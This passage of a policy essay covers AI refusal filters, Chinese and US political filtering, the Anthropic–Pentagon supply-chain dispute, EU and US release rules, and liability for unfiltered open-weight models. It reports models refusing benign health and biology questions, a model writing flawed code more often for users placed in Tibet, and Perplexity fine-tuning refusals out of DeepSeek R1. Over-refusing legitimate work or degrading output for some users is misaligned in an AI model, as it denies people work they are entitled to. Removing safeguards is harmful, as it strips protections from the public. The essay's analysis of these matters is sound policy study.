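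*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* suggests relying less on what users say about themselves. It proposes judging a request by how much it contributes to an attack, how much damage could follow, how difficult the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. Under such a policy, explaining an attack that has already happened should score well, because defenders need such explanations constantly. The filter's mistakes would do less harm, though it still couldn't tell what a user intends.

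Developers can also narrow the classifiers. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, and an Anthropic executive told Fortune (2026) at the launch that the company was already working on improvements. In August, Anthropic changed the biology classifier to trigger on far fewer benign requests. The 48.6 percent figure for health questions therefore describes only the June version. Repeating the same 500 questions would be a good test of the change.

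Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro provides the best evidence that a filter can get stricter without blocking much more legitimate work. Marshall and colleagues tested it in May and July 2026, and Google had apparently added a separate filter between the two tests. It refused 45.5 percent of risky biology requests in May and 73.5 percent in July, while its answers to benign questions changed by no more than about two percentage points. It still answered more than a quarter of the risky requests. Claude Opus 4.8 answered only about 5 percent of them, but it refused more than a tenth of the benign questions.

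## Who decides what is filtered and who answers for harm

When Google apparently made Gemini's biology filter stricter in the summer of 2026, nobody outside the company had a say. Few people object to filtering questions about dangerous viruses. But the techniques that train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas work just as well on questions about a massacre or an election, so it matters who decides which subjects are blocked.

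### Political filters

In China, the state decides much of what is filtered. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The services may not produce material that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity.

A technical standard of February 2024 turned this into a test. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The developer also writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. Because of the second list, a model that refuses everything would fail, much as harmless examples keep Anthropic's classifiers from blocking all chemistry.

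In January 2025 Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI models, put 1,360 politically sensitive prompts to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. R1 refused about 85 percent. Promptfoo had chosen subjects likely to cause refusals, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu later asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused roughly a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused under 3 percent. The Chinese models also refused more often in English, which suggests that censored Chinese web text isn't the only cause.

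Unlike a refusal, a slanted answer doesn't show the user that something is missing. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI has an interest in that comparison, but it was right to measure slant. OpenAI adopted partial answers to make its filter less annoying, but a developer could also use them to leave out a political fact without anyone noticing.

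Political training may affect unrelated work too. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) mentions tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. In one test, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 produced seriously flawed code 19 percent of the time normally, but 27 percent when the prompt placed the customer in Tibet. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this, and it could be an accidental side effect, like the broader bad behaviour that appeared when Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code.

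DeepSeek made R1's weights public, so outsiders could change the model. In February 2025 Perplexity published a version without the political filter. Its experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors, and the company fine-tuned R1 on about 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity reported that in its own tests the new model answered questions on these subjects and was still as good at mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity also chose the replacement answers, so users of this version got its editorial judgment instead of DeepSeek's.

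One of the best arguments for open weights is that they let Perplexity remove a filter that the original developer may have been legally required to include. But fine-tuning removes refusals about nerve gas just as easily. Developers have no known way to make refusals about weapons permanent while leaving political ones removable. The closest they can get is to leave knowledge about weapons out of the training data.

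The US government has tried to influence the political content of AI models through its purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these rules into contracts, mainly by requiring vendors to disclose how their models work and to let users report biased answers.

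The order had a real grievance behind it, because in 2024 Google's image generator had changed the race of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. The order is also much milder than the Chinese rules, since a company that ignores it loses the federal government as a customer but can still offer the same model to everyone else. However, it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, which is itself a partisan judgment about what neutrality means. A company that wants federal contracts may also find it cheaper to change its public model than to maintain two.

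### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

Seven months after that order, Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" for keeping two limits on military use of Claude that the government wanted removed.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. It had fewer restrictions than the public product and could, for example, support offensive hacking. (When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version in 2025, its filter blocked some of the agency's prompts.) But Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

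These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see what the military did with Claude. The safeguard that monitored Claude Gov couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the risk scores it recorded.

In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that an enemy might sabotage, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused,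 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation official in early March.

The government's best argument is that voters elect the president, who commands the military, but do not elect Anthropic. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department says that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without humans. If so, Anthropic's limits on these uses barely restrict the military, but a commander could still reasonably object to a supplier that reserves the right to interpret them during a war.

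Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to operate lethal weapons by itself. A manufacturer is well placed to judge that, and most people would want an aircraft company to say so if its plane couldn't fly safely in a storm. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law doesn't address. That may be true, but Congress would normally fix that gap, and Anthropic has no special authority to decide what the law should be.

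Anthropic could decline to sell, and the department could buy elsewhere. Amodei offered to help move the military to another supplier. The lawsuits are about whether the government could also punish the company by cutting it off from other federal business and from defence contractors.

Two courts ruled differently because the government had made its designations under two different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside one of the designations. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and she found nothing to suggest that the company would sabotage its own model. The department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and was still discussing how to use Mythos.

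On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority relied on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its intentions don't matter. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using an old one forever.

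Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering deliberate deception, since it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems to fit the purpose of the law better. Refusal training could itself count as a security risk under the majority's reading, because suppliers use it to make a product decline to do something.

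On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Meanwhile, the military has been moving away from Claude, and by September 10 it had shifted 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

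The same administration demanded fewer limits in February and suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June over a gap in a filter. Either action might be justified, but together they make a company's filter depend on what the executive branch currently wants. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, recorded in the week of the designation, Ball, a policy writer, called open weights an "insurance policy" against this kind of control. Ball, who had joined OpenAI by July, expected the dispute to increase demand for open models in the long run, but he doubted that anyone had worked out how to pay for them.

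Although open weights would have protected Anthropic's customers from the government, they wouldn't have protected anyone from the military. Nathan Lambert points out in the same conversation that some people worry the department could take an open model and use it for any purpose, with no supplier to object.

### Rules on releasing a model

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't list subjects that a model must refuse. It also excludes defence, so it wouldn't have settled a dispute like Anthropic's.

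Under the EU AI Act, developers who publish their model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide technical documentation to regulators or to companies that build on the model. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must also test them against attack, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

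A rough formula gives the number of operations:

**training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D***

*N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each word or piece of a word, and *D* is the number of such pieces in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A strong open-weight model can therefore avoid the presumption if its developer trains it efficiently. The Commission can still designate such a model by other criteria, but this isn't automatic.

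People who remove a model's filters can avoid legal duties more easily. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on ten million pieces of text would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 500,000 times less than that threshold. The rule makes sense for a hospital that adapts a model to write medical notes, but it also means that the Act's duties for general-purpose models rarely apply to people who make unfiltered ones. The new ban on nudifiers separately covers some of them.

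The United States has no general federal requirement to test or filter a model before releasing it. A June 2 order on catastrophic AI risks led to a framework that lets developers voluntarily submit advanced models for government review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three anonymous sources who say the framework covers the top American products but leaves out open-weight models. CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had finished the framework in August but still hadn't published it.

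If the sources are right, the framework provides for checks on models that their developers can fix or withdraw, but not on open models, which nobody can recall. One defence of this gap, that open models were less capable at the time, became much weaker within weeks, when GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in Chrome. A voluntary review in Washington would have had little influence over GLM-5.3's Chinese developer anyway.

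Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, but it lets them choose their own filters. The requirements apply whether or not a developer publishes its model weights.

China regulates what its public chatbots may write more strictly than any of these, but its developers have kept publishing weights that anyone can modify. That may change. On July 24 Uren described early reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of Chinese AI, including open-weight models. He doubted that the government would accept powerful models with easily removed safeguards for long. Moonshot published Kimi K3 three days later and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, so any restrictions came too late to stop those two releases.

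### Five parties to one crime

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model that refuses to write ransomware. A hobbyist in Ohio removes the refusals and uploads the modified version to a model-sharing site. A startup builds a paid coding assistant on that version, and a customer uses the assistant to attack a clinic and demand money.

The law is clearest about the customer, whose acts are extortion and computer crimes in almost any country. But he may live where the police can't reach him, and he may have spent the money, so the clinic will look for somebody else to sue.

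The startup is the most obvious target for a lawsuit, because it chose the model, sold the service and could have added a safety classifier. American courts have begun to allow product liability claims over chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question. That case also concerned harm to the user. When a user deliberately harms a stranger, the crime often relieves the supplier of liability unless the supplier should have foreseen it. A startup that advertises a model as refusing nothing will have trouble arguing that such a crime was unforeseeable.

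A hobbyist who releases an unfiltered model probably isn't an accomplice of a criminal who uses it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely by offering a general service that they knew terrorists used. The case concerned an anti-terrorism law, but its reasoning favours someone who makes a model available to everyone and has no connection with the attacker. It would help the hobbyist much less if he had advertised the model for ransomware.

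A model-sharing site can point to Section 230, an American law that protects websites from most civil claims over what their users post. Judges haven't settled how it applies to a file that produces new text after someone downloads it. In the European Union, a site that stores users' files generally avoids liability if it doesn't know about illegal content, or removes it promptly after finding out. But an unfiltered model usually isn't illegal content, so a site may have no duty to delete one even if it knows what it is storing.

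The Chinese developer would argue that it supplied a model with refusals and that someone else removed them. A manufacturer often has a defence when a buyer substantially alters its product, although in some American states the defence can depend on whether the manufacturer should have expected the alteration. The developer should have expected this one, because it knows that people routinely publish unfiltered versions of popular models.

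In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. This duty would have covered harm from versions that others had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing refusals costs a tiny fraction of that, so the original developers would have stayed responsible for nearly every unfiltered copy. Supporters of open weights feared that nobody would publish a large model on those terms, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

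A new Product Liability Directive will make European law clearer. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. An injured person won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so the hobbyist is probably exempt. The startup would not be exempt even if the defect came from the hobbyist's free model.

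The clinic couldn't claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals. A patient who suffered because the clinic's computers were down might try to claim, but she would have to show that an unfiltered model is defective even when it does exactly what its seller promised. She would also have to show that this model wrote the malicious code, which investigators can rarely establish. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm.

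A common principle in the economics of law is to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For a hosted model, that is the provider. The developer of an open-weight model can prevent the most harm before publication but almost none afterwards, when the application maker is usually best placed to prevent it. The principle offers little guidance when a criminal runs the model on his own computer, because nobody can then stop him at low cost.

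### Four proposals

Export controls are the fastest tool, as the June suspension showed. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can reduce risk only at the right chokepoints, because a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. American export rules also generally exempt information that is already public. The government would therefore have to target other things, such as unreleased weights, or the advanced chips and rented computing that users still need after downloading a model.

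The US government can't stop Chinese developers such as Moonshot from publishing their model weights, though it can stop American companies from sending theirs abroad. Uren reports that US officials threatened in July to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to them. That could make the companies' next models harder to train, but it wouldn't remove the models people have already downloaded. Uren opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models because defenders such as Hugging Face have needed them. Controls strict enough to have an effect may mostly restrict American developers and worry their foreign customers.

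The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, wants more American open-weight models. Leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models without being accused of collusion. The institute proposes that companies using the safe harbour be required, in exchange, to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. The proposal wouldn't shield a developer from lawsuits over what people do with its model.

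This would make the United States less dependent on Chinese developers and put an outside evaluation before each irreversible release. But a release schedule creates pressure to pass the evaluation. If Krueger is right that tests can reveal danger but can't prove safety, companies would be promising regular releases without being able to prove that they are safe. The evaluators would also have to test each model with its refusals removed, since somebody will remove them. It also seems odd to make cooperation on security depend on publishing weights, since a company that thinks its model is too dangerous to publish may be the one that most needs to cooperate.

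Under a licensing system, a developer would need official permission before releasing a sufficiently capable model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested something like this to the US Senate in May 2023. Its main advantage is that the regulator acts while the developer can still hold back or fix the model. Licensing also doesn't rely on the developer's goodwill, which makes it the most direct answer to the unilateralist's curse, at least within one country.

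Critics usually object that licences protect large companies from competition, and that Altman had an interest in proposing them. The Anthropic dispute suggests a worse problem, which is that officials could use licences to punish companies for their opinions. Judge Lin found that the government had already done this to Anthropic with a law meant for saboteurs. Refusing a licence would be easier, and an official with that power could ask for political filters as well as biological ones. A good licensing law would limit the regulator to a short list of severe physical dangers, require published reasons and give developers a quick appeal to a court. Those limits would help, but the D.C. Circuit's decision shows how far judges may defer to the executive when it cites national security.

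Lawmakers could instead put duties on the businesses that host models. Model-sharing sites, which store the files, could be required to remove models advertised for crime or to verify the people who download the most dangerous ones. Computing hosts, which run models for paying customers, could have to check who those customers are and watch for signs of an attack.

The best objection to imposing duties on sharing sites is that lawmakers would find a model's purpose as hard to define as Hugging Face does, and a site that faces fines for mistakes will delete anything doubtful. Computing hosts can do more to prevent harm, because most small-time criminals would have to rent the hardware for the largest models. But a host that looks for attacks has to examine what its customers write, which reduces their privacy. A hospital that chose an open-weight model to keep its records confidential could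 avoid this monitoring by running the model on its own machines, although a well-funded gang could do the same.
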